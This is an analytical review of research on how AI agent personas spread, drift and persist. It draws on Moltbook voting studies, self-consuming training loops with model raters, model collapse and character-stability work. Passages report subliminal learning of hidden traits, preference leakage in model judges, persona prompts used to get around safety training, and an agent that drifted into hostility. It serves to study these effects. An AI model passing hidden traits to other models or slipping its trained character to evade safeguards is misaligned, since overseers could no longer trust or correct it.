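The evidence that content affects upvotes is Wieczorek's philosophy result and the higher response to longer posts, and neither is strong evidence of a preference. However, nobody has compared the upvotes of posts that differ only in self-description or values, so agents could prefer certain self-descriptions or values without it appearing in any of these studies.

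Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the author's karma was the feature most closely associated with whether a post received a response, followed by the author's number of followers. Posts by agents with more than 1,000 karma got a response 95.8% of the time and averaged 7.9 upvotes. But karma comes from upvotes, so a successful post raises its author's karma and may also benefit from it. A study would need each author's karma at the time of posting to separate the two effects.

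Studies also differ on whether karma reflects an agent's standing among other agents. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers and interprets this correlation as a sign of trust, while Zerhoudi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.001.

A few outlier accounts may explain the disagreement, because they can hide a relationship that holds for everyone else. The five agents with the most karma held 551,000 points, about 17% of all the karma in the data, but had written only ten posts each on average. The top agent had 235,000 points and four posts. No post in the data had more than 7,858 upvotes, so four posts could have earned it at most about 31,000. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that these accounts received their karma from outside the voting system. The karma could also have come from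 posts that were later deleted, or from manufactured votes like Shellraiser's that the site later removed from posts but not from karma.

Unearned karma could still affect votes, because an agent with a prestige bias responds to the karma count it sees and can't easily check how the account got it. If an account with unearned karma adopted a distinctive persona, the persona might benefit from a reputation that other agents hadn't given the account.

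The evidence that feed position drives upvotes is the most indirect, but this explanation fits the most facts. The number of comments was the only feature that correlated substantially with upvotes (0.317). Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest a loop in which early upvotes move a post up the feed, where it attracts comments and more upvotes. The timing of comments also suggests that agents respond to whatever the feed is showing them. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds. In De Marzo and colleagues' data, a ten-hour-old post gained comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. The agents on the public wiki also wrote mostly on pages that had just appeared in the feed.

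Good posts would attract both comments and upvotes even without the loop, so the correlation does not prove that the loop exists. None of these studies had a record of which posts each agent saw. In an experiment on a human platform, which Zerhoudi and colleagues cite, researchers gave randomly chosen items a single upvote, which made further upvotes 32% more likely. The same test on Moltbook would separate the effect of an early vote from the effect of a post's quality.

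None of these accounts explains one pattern in the votes. On Moltbook, a discussion with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. De Marzo and colleagues tested and ruled out four possible causes: downvotes, early saturation of votes, author standing and contentious content. The pattern held among authors with low, middling and high karma, so standing does not explain why upvotes grow more slowly than comments, though it may still affect votes.

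The early checklist's lack of an upvote step cannot explain the pattern either. If agents were only less likely to vote, posts of every size would have fewer upvotes, but the largest discussions would still have ten times as many as discussions a tenth of their size.

### Owners and scripts

Votes and posts on Moltbook do not always come from a model acting on its own judgement. The security firm Wiz, which De Marzo and colleagues cite, found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues, however, counted 106,916 X accounts that owners had linked to their agents, almost all with a single agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms.

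The two counts cover different sets of agents, and one person can own many X accounts. Of the linked X accounts, 71% had a default picture and no description. These accounts may belong to people who rarely use X, but accounts created in bulk would look the same. If one person runs many agents with similar prompts, apparent agreement among independent agents may reflect that person's choice.

Owners also write their agents' instructions and can dictate posts. Agents' profiles share little vocabulary with their owners' profiles on X. Owners tend to mention founding companies and cryptocurrency, while agents describe themselves as helpful assistants. Agents therefore don't copy their owners' self-descriptions, but this is little evidence of who decided what a particular post would say.

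De Marzo and colleagues argue that people could not have directed so many interactions one by one. That is convincing for the typical post, but a few posts received most of the upvotes, and a person could affect what thousands of agents see by writing just one of those.

Scripts may also affect vote totals. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest agents that were still active near the end of their study and found that 26% of the gaps between actions lasted less than a second. The most active agent had a median gap of 0.012 seconds. A model would not normally read a post and write a reply that quickly, so some of this output probably came from programs that post prepared text in batches. If similar programs also vote, those votes are not evidence of what models like, and there is no way to identify them from vote totals alone.

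### What the site can show about personas

A persona can be common on Moltbook, much discussed or highly rated, and these do not go together reliably.

Identity was a common topic almost from the start. Li and colleagues analysed the titles of posts written by 4 February, about a week after the launch, and found a concentration of posts about agents' identity and consciousness. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted 2.5 million posts and comments into nine categories, and identity was the largest, with 22.5%. Since the theme was prominent in the first week, voting had little time to make it common. The agents' default habits are a more likely explanation, since most agents ran on the same framework and many on similar models.

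Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the agents' uniform self-descriptions and flattering tone to the underlying models, because neither trait changed after any of the six edits to the site's instructions. However, none of those edits changed the personality file that OpenClaw gives each agent, so that file could also be responsible.

Comments are a poor measure of approval. According to the classifier Zerhoudi and colleagues used, 64.6% of comments did not support, dispute or rephrase what they replied to. One post listed 99,463 comments but had two upvotes. In the longer record, spam attacks on fewer than 1% of posts produced about half of all stored comments. The extra comments on identity posts in Wieczorek's sample might reflect real interest, or such posts might be easy for an agent to answer. A comment could still help a persona spread, because an agent that replies to a post has usually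 had the post's text in its context.

Upvotes are the closest thing to a rating on Moltbook, and the philosophy result is the only sign that they favour a kind of persona. If that result is real, and if every upvote led to the same number of copies, a philosophical persona would grow from 1% to 50% of posts in about ten rounds of copying. If agents visit every thirty minutes, that could take as little as five hours. But nobody has measured how many copies an upvote produces. If most upvoted posts are never imitated, even a large advantage in votes would barely change the mix of personas.

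Turnover would have weakened the effect further in the early months. Of the agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7% had stopped more than two days before the 40-day study ended. An agent that leaves can pass on what it copied only through its old posts, and each new agent starts with the default files. Newcomers therefore keep pulling the population back towards its default habits, even if other habits get more upvotes.

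Selection may be easier to detect on the quieter site of autumn 2026, because few new agents arrive. De Marzo and colleagues collected public data that cover the whole period. Researchers could pick out unusual phrases and self-descriptions in posts with many upvotes and in similar posts with few. They could then check which ones the agents that commented on those posts later used, and compare these agents with others active at the same time. If phrases from the highly upvoted posts spread further among posts with equal exposure in the feed, that would be evidence that approval itself helps a persona spread.

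## What happens when model ratings enter training

Developers can train models on text chosen by raters in a repeating loop. In each round, a model writes several responses to each prompt, and a rater picks one. The developer trains the next model on the picks, and that model writes the responses for the next round. In some loops, it also replaces the rater.

A fixed rater favors the same traits every round, so anyone who knows its preferences can predict roughly what the final model will be like. If each new model becomes the next rater, the rater's preferences may shift along with its writing, and small differences in the early rounds can determine the outcome.

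### From AI feedback to character training

Developers have used both fixed raters and raters that change during training. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model compare pairs of answers against written principles. They trained a preference model on these comparisons, then used its scores as the reward for training the writer, while the rater stayed the same. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had one model both write answers and score them. They trained it to favor its highest-scored answers over its lowest-scored ones, and the resulting model did both jobs in the next round.

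In Anthropic's character training, Claude writes answers and ranks them by how well they fit a written list of traits. A new version of Claude could have different preferences when it ranks answers in the next round, but the list can stay the same, which presumably limits how much the standard changes.

Character training affects personas directly, as did the reward that spread mentions of goblins through ChatGPT. Research on loops that run for many rounds is less directly about personas. It consists of mathematical models that could apply to any trait, and experiments on images, text length, news topics and grammar. No published experiment seems to have run such a loop with model raters and measured the resulting persona, so what follows about personas is mostly extrapolation.

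### Retraining on chosen outputs

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out the long-run result of a training loop with a fixed rater. One of their examples is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. Users enlarge the one they like, and the enlarged pictures go into a public dataset that developers can train on.

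In the mathematical version, a rater sees K outputs and picks output x with probability

exp(r(x)) / (sum of exp(r) over all K outputs)

where r is the reward, a number for how much the rater likes an output. The next model then reproduces the distribution of the picks exactly. When K is very large, each round changes the probabilities as the exponential reward formula does, and t rounds are equivalent to a single run of reward training whose KL penalty has a strength of 1/t. More rounds thus correspond to a weaker penalty, and a long series of mild choices can change a model as much as one run of strong reward training.

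Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least

(K − 1)/K × Var(exp(r)) / exp(r*)

where r* is the highest reward the first model can reach. The variance appears because choosing only helps if the outputs differ in reward. As low-reward outputs disappear, the variance falls to zero and the improvement stops. The final model produces only outputs with the highest reward.

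Differences that don't affect the reward can survive. If a rater rewarded only candour, the final model would always be candid, but its candid answers would have the same mix of jokes and solemnity as the first model's candid answers. The proof assumes that the rater never changes, that the reward has an upper limit and that training copies the picks perfectly. The result about the final mix also requires the first model to sometimes produce outputs with the highest reward. Perfect copying is the least realistic of these assumptions, because real training uses a limited sample and makes errors.

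The persona that raters prefer spreads faster when they choose from more texts at a time. Suppose that persona A beats persona B in 55% of paired comparisons. If raters choose between two texts, A's share rises from p to p + 0.1 × p(1 − p) each round, and A grows from 1% to 50% in 48 rounds. If they choose from a very large number of texts, the same growth takes 23 rounds.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on a generator of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. In each round the generator made 50,000 images, an image classifier rated them, and the researchers kept 2,500 based on the ratings. When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, airplanes displaced the other nine classes.

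In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. The classes, such as airplanes and cats, still became more and more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some than others. A persona whose texts happened to be easier to judge might gain in the same way from a judge that rewards clarity.

### How much reference text it takes

Training sets usually contain some text that no rater chose. Ferbach and colleagues represent this by mixing the chosen outputs with a fixed reference distribution, which can be real data or the first model's output. Reward still ends up above the reference level, but there is now a limit to how far the model can move from the reference distribution. Suppose raters choose one of K outputs each time, and the chosen outputs make up a fraction η of the training data. If η is below 1/K, no output can become more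 than (1 − η)/(1 − ηK) times as common as it is in the reference data. For example, if raters choose between two outputs and one-third of the training data is chosen text, no output can become more than twice as common.

The table shows what this means for persona A if it has 1% of the reference text and wins 55% of paired comparisons.

| Chosen text as a share of training data | A's long-run share |
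|---|---|
| 33% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 6.4% |
| 95% | 48% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% |

A's long-run share rises steeply once η exceeds about 91%. When A is rare, choosing multiplies its share by 1.1 each round, but mixing keeps only a fraction η of that, so A can grow far beyond its reference share only if 1.1 × η is greater than 1. For a persona that wins 75% of comparisons, the threshold for η is 67%. A modest amount of reference text can therefore limit the spread of a slightly preferred persona, but not a strongly preferred one.

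The KL penalty in preference training has a similar effect, as long as the developer always measures it against the same starting model. If the developer instead measures it against the latest model in each round, every round can move the persona a little further, and these changes add up.

### When the rater changes with the writer

A changing rater can speed up a loop, for example when raters prefer familiar personas. Suppose a rater gives each persona a reward of c times the logarithm of the rater's own probability of writing in that persona. Suppose also that c is 0.1, the first model writes in persona A 60% of the time, and raters choose from very many texts. If the first model does all the rating, persona A's share passes 99% after 104 rounds.

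If the latest model always does the rating, the rule becomes

new odds = (old odds)^(1 + c)

This is the formula for conformist bias with f = 1.1, and A passes 99% in 26 rounds. A model that rates familiar text higher and helps select its successor's training data therefore has the same effect as conformist bias, even if it has no information about how common a persona is.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) modelled a related loop with human raters in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. A rater's taste is a set of weights on features such as tone or topic, and it moves a little towards the generative model's average output after every round. When all the training data are outputs that raters chose, any distinctive output can take over completely if the first model and the raters' initial taste both lean far enough towards it. With enough reference data in the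 training mix, the loop reaches the same end state from every starting point.

The proof's definition of "enough" is extremely strict. Meeting it guarantees stability, but a loop can be stable without doing so. If a parameter for how decisively raters choose is set to 1, chosen outputs can make up only about 0.3% of the training data. The experiments set the parameter to 5, which lowers the limit to practically zero. Yet when chosen images made up 10% of the data, all ten classes of photograph kept roughly equal shares, whether the raters initially preferred airplanes or cats.

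Without reference images, airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds when the rater initially favoured them, and cats took over when it initially favoured cats. The rater's taste moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, so a fixed rater would have produced much the same result. Wei and colleagues report that one class also took over when they varied this speed. The runs confirm that early preferences can decide which class takes over, but they give little evidence of how much the rater's drift contributes.

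A rater's favouritism can also grow without any training. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models revise their own answers using their own feedback. The texts became more fluent, but the models increasingly overrated them. Larger models showed less of this bias, and accurate external feedback reduced it. The six models are now old. The tasks were translation, constrained writing and mathematics, where favouring one's own answer is easier to identify as an error than favouring a persona would be.

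### Raters that disagree

With one fixed rater, the loop removes everything except that rater's favourites. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) examined a loop with two raters, in which rater 1 makes each choice with probability q and rater 2 makes it otherwise. If their favourites are very different, the model settles on a mixture in which rater 1's favourites make up a share of about q.

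With two personas, we can calculate the result for milder preferences too. Suppose that rater 1 would choose A over B in a fraction s of paired comparisons, and rater 2 would choose B over A equally often. If the raters actually choose from a very large number of texts, A's long-run share is

(q − (1 − s)) / (2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and 100% if it is above one. With s = 0.8 and q = 0.3, A keeps 17% of the texts. If rater 1 makes 20% of the choices or fewer, A disappears.

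This protection depends on the number of candidates. When A is rare and s is 0.8, rater 1 multiplies A's share by four when choosing from a very large number of texts, but by only 1.6 when choosing from two. The smaller gain doesn't make up for the rounds in which rater 2 chooses. To keep A from disappearing, rater 1 must make more than 35% of the choices when there are four candidates, and more than half when there are two. A panel that compares answers in pairs could therefore eliminate the minority's persona even though the theory for large sets of candidates predicts a mixture.

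The experiments also show that a minority needs substantial influence to affect variety. Falahati and colleagues measured variety among the ten classes of photograph by entropy, which is zero if only one class remains and 2.30 if all are equally common. Entropy was 0.03 with one rater, 1.10 with two equally influential raters and 1.69 with five. When two raters' influence was split 30:70, entropy was only 0.04, so the minority had almost no effect.

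They also retrained the small language model GPT-2 with two raters that preferred different text lengths. The further apart these lengths were, the more varied the model's output remained. If this applies to personas, raters with clearly opposed preferences would preserve more variety than raters that differ only slightly.

When two raters filter the same outputs in turn, the result depends on whether their top choices overlap. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a company that chooses what to train on and a public that then chooses which outputs to share. If some outputs are top choices for both, only those survive. Otherwise, the outputs that survive are the ones the public prefers among the company's top choices. A persona that was a top choice for only one side would therefore be lost whenever another persona was a top choice for both.

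The company's advantage seems to depend on details of the model. If both filters had their full exponential effect in every round, their order wouldn't matter, and the output with the highest combined reward would win.

Models from different companies can also train on one another's chosen outputs. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, tested this with two image generators, one with a reward for warm colours and the other for cool colours. Raising the share of chosen images in the first generator's data from 50% to 60% improved its score when no more than 30% of its synthetic images came from the other generator. It lowered the score when more than 30% did, because the additional images increasingly reflected the opposite preference.

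A developer who collected highly rated text from the web could face the same problem, because some of it would come from other companies' models and raters might have liked it for traits the developer didn't want. When Zhang and colleagues tried a text version with two small models, one for summaries and one for paraphrases, neither model's score on its own task changed much. Each model received texts from the other's task, and these mostly influenced how it did that task. Likewise, casual forum posts might affect a model's persona on forums more than its persona when helping with a tax return.

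### Model collapse needs no preference

A model retrained on its own output can also lose variety, even when nobody chooses among the outputs. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the two stages of this "model collapse" that Shumailov and colleagues (2024) distinguished. In early collapse, the model loses the rare parts of the original data. In late collapse, its output narrows until it no longer resembles the original data.

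Part of the cause is the same random drift that affects copying between agents. Variety here means the chance that two randomly chosen texts have different personas. If each new model learns only from N texts by the previous one, variety falls on average by 1/N of its current value each round, so it halves in 69 rounds when N is 100 and in about 35,000 rounds when N is 50,000. Real models can lose variety faster because they also make errors in learning and developers often favor more probable outputs when sampling.

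Repeating a run can help researchers tell whether selection or drift caused a collapse to one persona. If a fixed rater is selecting from a large sample, the same persona should win every time. Different personas can win under drift alone, although those that start out common win more often. Getting the same winner every time doesn't prove selection, because a model's default habits can also produce that result.

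Keeping the old data can prevent most of the loss from drift. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse no longer occurred when developers added each model's output to the existing data instead of replacing that data. In the two-persona example, suppose the pool starts with 100 texts by people, and each model learns from the whole pool and then adds 100 texts. Each addition is a smaller part of the pool than the last, so its random errors matter less. On average, drift removes less than 1% of the original variety, however many rounds follow.

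Researchers still disagree about how well this works. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that mixing in real data does not solve the problem unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Position* (2025), which disputes the more alarming accounts of collapse, argues that when data accumulate, errors stay within a limit even as the real share falls towards zero. The two papers partly measure different things. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixed training set with an equally large set of real data, while *Position* examines whether errors keep growing from round to round. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) finds that accumulation works for sufficiently well-behaved models but some models collapse anyway.

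When chosen texts accumulate across rounds, a rater's preference still favors the same persona every round, but its effect can be much slower. Persona A, with its 1.2-fold rating advantage, needed 26 rounds to grow from 1% to 50% when each round's texts replaced the last. If each round instead adds the same amount of chosen text to a pool that keeps everything, persona A needs about 30 billion rounds. If AI output grows so fast that new chosen text always makes up half of the pool, it needs about 49 rounds. How quickly ratings could change a persona through pretraining therefore depends heavily on how much of the training data is recent.

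### How a model's own biases accumulate

Iterated learning is the study of what happens when each learner learns from the previous learner's output. Mathematical models often use Bayesian learners, which combine what they observe with a prior, the expectations they had beforehand. The first learner's output reflects its prior a little, and the next learner adds the same prior again. Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that such a chain can end up reflecting only the prior, whatever data it started with.

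Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, applied this idea to LLMs that learn from text by earlier LLMs. Their theory predicts that small initial biases will grow with each generation if learning from examples in a prompt works roughly like Bayesian learning. Their experiments with several LLMs supported the predictions. For personas, this suggests that a model's usual way of describing itself would return over successive generations, even if the first training texts described something else. Default habits have the same effect among agents that copy one another.

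In the theory, ratings that select texts between generations can also work against the prior or strengthen it, depending on what they reward. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested this in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, using the language models LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B over ten generations. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages. The researchers kept either all of them, a random 70%, or the 70% that a larger model rated highest. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the kept passages, so changes could pass to the next generation only through the text.

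LLaMA-2-13B rated how well a passage conveyed information, based on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it contradicted itself and whether a summary would preserve its meaning. The researchers separately measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, this consistency rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Filtering by rating sustained it, unlike filtering at random.

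The random filter, the control that *Moloch's Bargain* lacked, shows that the benefit came from which passages the rater chose, not from training on fewer of them. Guo and colleagues repeated the test with Flan-T5-XL, a rater from another model family, and concluded that the benefit didn't come from the original rater preferring text by related models.

This experiment is close to what a study of personas needs, because a model chose the text and its choices affected later models. But it measured sentence structure, and the rater never changed. Ordinary retraining also removed rare forms before common ones, and expressions that depend on social context before basic grammar. A persona relies heavily on such expressions, so it might fade early in a loop where raters don't reward it, though nobody has tested this.

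### Traits that raters cannot see

In the experiment on sentence structure, the rater preserved a trait it did not score. Selection can preserve such a trait whenever it tends to occur in texts that raters score highly for other reasons, as goblin metaphors did in ChatGPT's playful answers.

Raters can also favour a persona because they helped to create it. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examines cases where one LLM writes the training data for a student model, and the same or a related LLM later judges the student's answers. The judges clearly favoured their own students. The bias was stronger for smaller students and for some types of question, and it was hardest to detect in subjective judgements.

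The study did not measure personas, but its result is relevant because judgements about a persona are mostly subjective. It suggests that the own-model premium can extend to models that other companies build. If one company trains a model on text by another company's chatbot and then uses that chatbot as the judge, the chatbot may rate habits the model copied from it as good writing and give the model higher scores. Training on those scores would strengthen the habits. A judge with no connection to the chatbot could show how much of the score comes from this relationship.

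Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a trait could pass between models through text that shows no sign of it, an effect they call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes one version of the experiment, in which the researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a student model on the numbers. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes gave answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

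Of the training results discussed here, this one concerns personas most directly, since the students picked up both a stated preference and a playful voice, but it involved no ratings. A rater that saw only the numbers would have no reason to prefer those by the cat-loving teacher. The trait would spread through training, even if every text that mentions cats were removed. In the Price equation, this spread would count as change during copying. Ratings could still help the trait indirectly, for example if the cat-loving teacher also wrote better number sequences.

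The main limit is that the teacher and student must share a base model or have very closely matched ones. When Cloud and colleagues used unrelated base models, the student generally did not pick up the teacher's trait. Hidden traits are therefore a greater concern when a company trains several versions of one base model on each other's output than when it trains on text from a competitor's model. Switching to a new base model should prevent hidden traits from passing, although the new model could still learn any trait visible in the text.

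The training method may matter too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. The paper studies models with public weights, because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes the GPT models in which Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect. If the explanation also holds for those GPT models, developers who train all of a model's weights would have less reason to worry about hidden traits.

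## Whether a model's character survives peer ratings

A developer who trains a model to be candid, or an owner who tells an agent to talk like a pirate, presumably wants that character to last once other agents start voting on its outputs. The character might not last, for any of three reasons. The agent's output can drift, an operator can rewrite its instructions (perhaps because the old character earned few votes), or the mix of agents can change while each agent stays the same.

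When owners withdraw more agents of one persona than another, the change in the population is easy to mistake for drift in individual agents. Suppose a forum has 50 candid agents and 50 flattering ones, and no agent ever changes. If the owners of 20 candid agents lose interest and withdraw them, the candid share falls from 50% to 37.5%. Anyone who sampled the forum's posts would see candour decline, but a developer who tested the remaining candid agents would find them as candid as before.

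### Moltbook agents after their most popular post

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of drift under ratings. The researchers combined ten public datasets covering about 148,000 Moltbook agents between 27 January and 28 February, and treated each agent's profile description as its stated persona. They converted descriptions and posts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The cosine similarity between two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

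Feng and colleagues measured how similar each agent's posts were to its description before and after its most upvoted post. The analysis covered the 9,214 agents with a description of at least 50 characters, at least three posts and at least one post with a positive score. For 71% of them, the later posts were less similar to the description than the earlier ones. Mean similarity fell by about a quarter, from 0.345 to 0.256. Agents with more upvotes on their top post were more likely to have drifted. The researchers conclude that social rewards draw agents away from their stated identities.

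But posts after a peak are also later posts, and similarity fell with time anyway. Among agents active for at least seven days, the average similarity of everything they had written so far fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. This running average understates the decline. If agents wrote the same amount each day and similarity fell steadily, the seventh day's texts alone would average about 0.443, a fall of 0.066 in six days, compared with 0.089 around the most popular post. The daily figure includes comments, so the two are not strictly comparable, but much of the drift could be due to time.

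Spam is another possible cause. Automated token messages made up 57.2% of all posts in the data, and 96% on 9 February. The description of the before-and-after comparison includes no step to remove them. If a token message scored 0.1 against a typical profile, an agent whose later posts were 36% token messages could show the whole average fall even if its other posts stayed the same.

The study had no control group of agents of the same age, posting in the same weeks, whose posts earned no votes, so it can't separate the effect of votes from the effects of time and spam. A simpler check would be to treat a random post from each agent as its most popular one and repeat the calculation. If similarity fell as much around the random posts, the votes would not explain the drop. The link with the number of upvotes is harder to dismiss, but agents with a very popular post may also have joined earlier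 or posted more, which would have given them more time to stray.

It is also doubtful that the measure captures a persona. When Feng and colleagues paired texts with the descriptions of randomly chosen agents, the median similarity was 0.491, well above both averages in the drift result. The two calculations used different sets of texts, which may explain some of the difference. But the researchers also set a threshold for a match that 5% of random pairings exceed, and only 5.8% of posts and 11% of comments matched their author's description. Most posts were therefore hardly closer to their author's description than to a random agent's, even before any drift.

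Part of the reason may be that embeddings respond strongly to subject matter. An agent that writes about tax law in a pirate's voice is in character, but its posts may not resemble a profile about the sea. We also cannot be sure that the same author wrote the posts before and after. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone with an API key (a password for programs) could post as any registered agent.

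So later posts matched profiles less well than earlier posts did, but Feng and colleagues have not shown that upvotes were the reason.

### Thirteen agents with fixed instructions

An experiment from May 2026 seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One agent kept the default configuration. Four had a different persona file (SOUL.md), four ran on different models, and four had different rules about autonomy and memory.

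The persona files made the largest difference. All five agents in the table ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in these files. Disagreement phrases include mild ones such as "however" and "but".

| Agent | Line from its persona file | Words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | "Less is more." | 9 | 0 | 3 |
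| Mirror | "Connection is the highest form of intelligence." | 84 | 5 | 8 |
| Control | (default file) | 92 | 8 | 11 |
| Contrarian | "Disagreement is a gift, not an attack." | 122 | 23 | 33 |
| Explainer | "Clarity is kindness." | 261 | 6 | 11 |

Changing the model while keeping the default file had a smaller effect, with averages from 96 words for GPT-5.4 to 216 for Claude Opus 4.7.

Some of these results are just an agent following explicit instructions. Oracle's file included instructions never to ask questions and to prefer one precise sentence to a paragraph. Sessions also started about every twenty minutes, each with a message reminding the five agents to engage "per your SOUL.md personality". An agent that reads its file only once, at the start of a long session, might show weaker effects. Each configuration had only one agent, so some of the smaller differences could come from what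 each agent happened to read.

The more serious limits here are that Wilson and colleagues prevented the agents from editing their persona files and did not measure the effect of votes. They report averages for the whole week, so an agent could have become more like its neighbours during that time without the results showing it. The experiment shows that a persona file can keep agents on the same site very different from one another, but not how long that lasts without reminders or whether popular agents change more than unpopular ones.

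The ban on editing also removed one way that drift could persist after a session ended. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md instructs an agent to read and update its files, and to tell the user if it changes SOUL.md itself. Wilson and colleagues blocked such edits because of an earlier report of an agent that drifted in personality and became hostile.

### Inertia in agents, and edits by their owners

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) tested more directly whether Moltbook agents respond to approval, and describes them as having "profound individual inertia". Their content changed very little over time, and the most active agents changed least. Agents did not adapt what they wrote in response to community feedback, and those that interacted directly did not become more alike. The paper attributes each agent's development to its underlying model or initial prompt.

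This conflicts with the causal claim in *MoltNet* but not necessarily with its numbers. An agent unaffected by votes can still stray from its profile because it starts posting token messages, or because its first post was an introduction and its later ones were not. If upvotes shaped agents, we would expect their later posts to resemble the ones that did well. Feng and colleagues measured only the distance from the profile, which would grow whichever way an agent moved. Wilson and colleagues' results fit inertia, though they would also fit a slow response to votes that a week of averages hides.

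Agents do seem to change over longer periods. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* analysed 30,076 regularly active agents over nearly five months and measured how varied each agent's output was within a week. This variety started at roughly half the distance between two unrelated Reddit posts and fell by 0.013 a week over an agent's first four weeks. The researchers also compared agents of different ages within the same calendar week, which rules out site-wide causes such as a wave of spam, and still found a fall of 0.010 a week. *MoltNet* does not make this comparison.

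An agent that discusses fewer subjects may still be in character. One built to discuss food prices might follow its instructions more closely as it dropped other subjects. The study did not examine whether votes caused the narrowing, and an agent that keeps rereading its own notes could narrow its subjects without votes.

Of 53 agent owners who answered a survey for the same study, 50 had changed their agent's set-up, and about two-thirds did so at least weekly. One interviewed owner had set an agent to talk about food affordability, then added finance because it was "always responding to the same stuff". Another was mostly indifferent to the content of the agent's posts, provided they brought in karma and nobody marked them as spam.

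An owner like that can make ratings shape an agent's character even when the agent ignores votes. If the owner reads the karma count, rewrites the file and keeps whichever version scores best, the character will follow the ratings as surely as if the agent had tried to win votes. To outside observers, this would look like drift. Researchers would need a dated history of each agent's files to distinguish the owner's edits from drift, and public scrapes of posts don't contain one. The survey covered only owners of unusually distinctive agents, so the typical owner may intervene less.

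### What keeps a character in place inside a model

A file maintains a model's character only while the model reads it and gives it enough weight. Training can build the character into the model itself, and researchers have begun to measure character traits in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues showed that a trait such as flattery corresponds roughly to a direction in these numbers, which they called a persona vector. The further the activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the model's output shows the trait. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait, including during training, or add it to the activations to strengthen the trait.

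In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to whole characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. In all three models, the roles differed most in how much they resembled the model's ordinary helpful manner. The researchers subtracted the average of all the role-playing activations from the default assistant's activations to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis.

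They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. Messages demanding that the model reflect on its own workings or describe what its experience was like had a particularly strong effect. Moltbook is full of such messages, so an agent there could leave its usual character just from reading them, even without the influence of votes.

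The content of the latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model that has drifted while discussing consciousness should therefore come most of the way back when somebody asks it to fix a spreadsheet. If so, this drift would reach later sessions only through memory files or training data.

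Lu and colleagues also found a way to limit the movement, called activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along the axis. The threshold τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the formula adds 2 in the assistant's direction when the model is at 3 and changes nothing when it is at 7. Capping activations at several layers at once cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to get around safety training, with no loss on tests of ability. The researchers conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant persona.

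Capping could damage an intended character other than the standard assistant. A pirate is meant to be some distance from the assistant, and holding it close would remove the character that its owner chose. An angel and a demon sit at similar distances from the assistant, although only the demon makes a model much more likely to give harmful answers. Protecting a particular character would require a direction for that character.

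Training can also protect a model's character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small models eleven characters, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately malicious ones. Each model first learned from a teacher model's answers. It then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character, held 2,000 conversations with itself and trained on the results.

To test how firmly the models held their characters, the researchers told them to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. Models given a character in their system prompt often went back to sounding like a standard assistant. Models trained to have a character mostly kept it, and were also more reliable on average than models steered with vectors.

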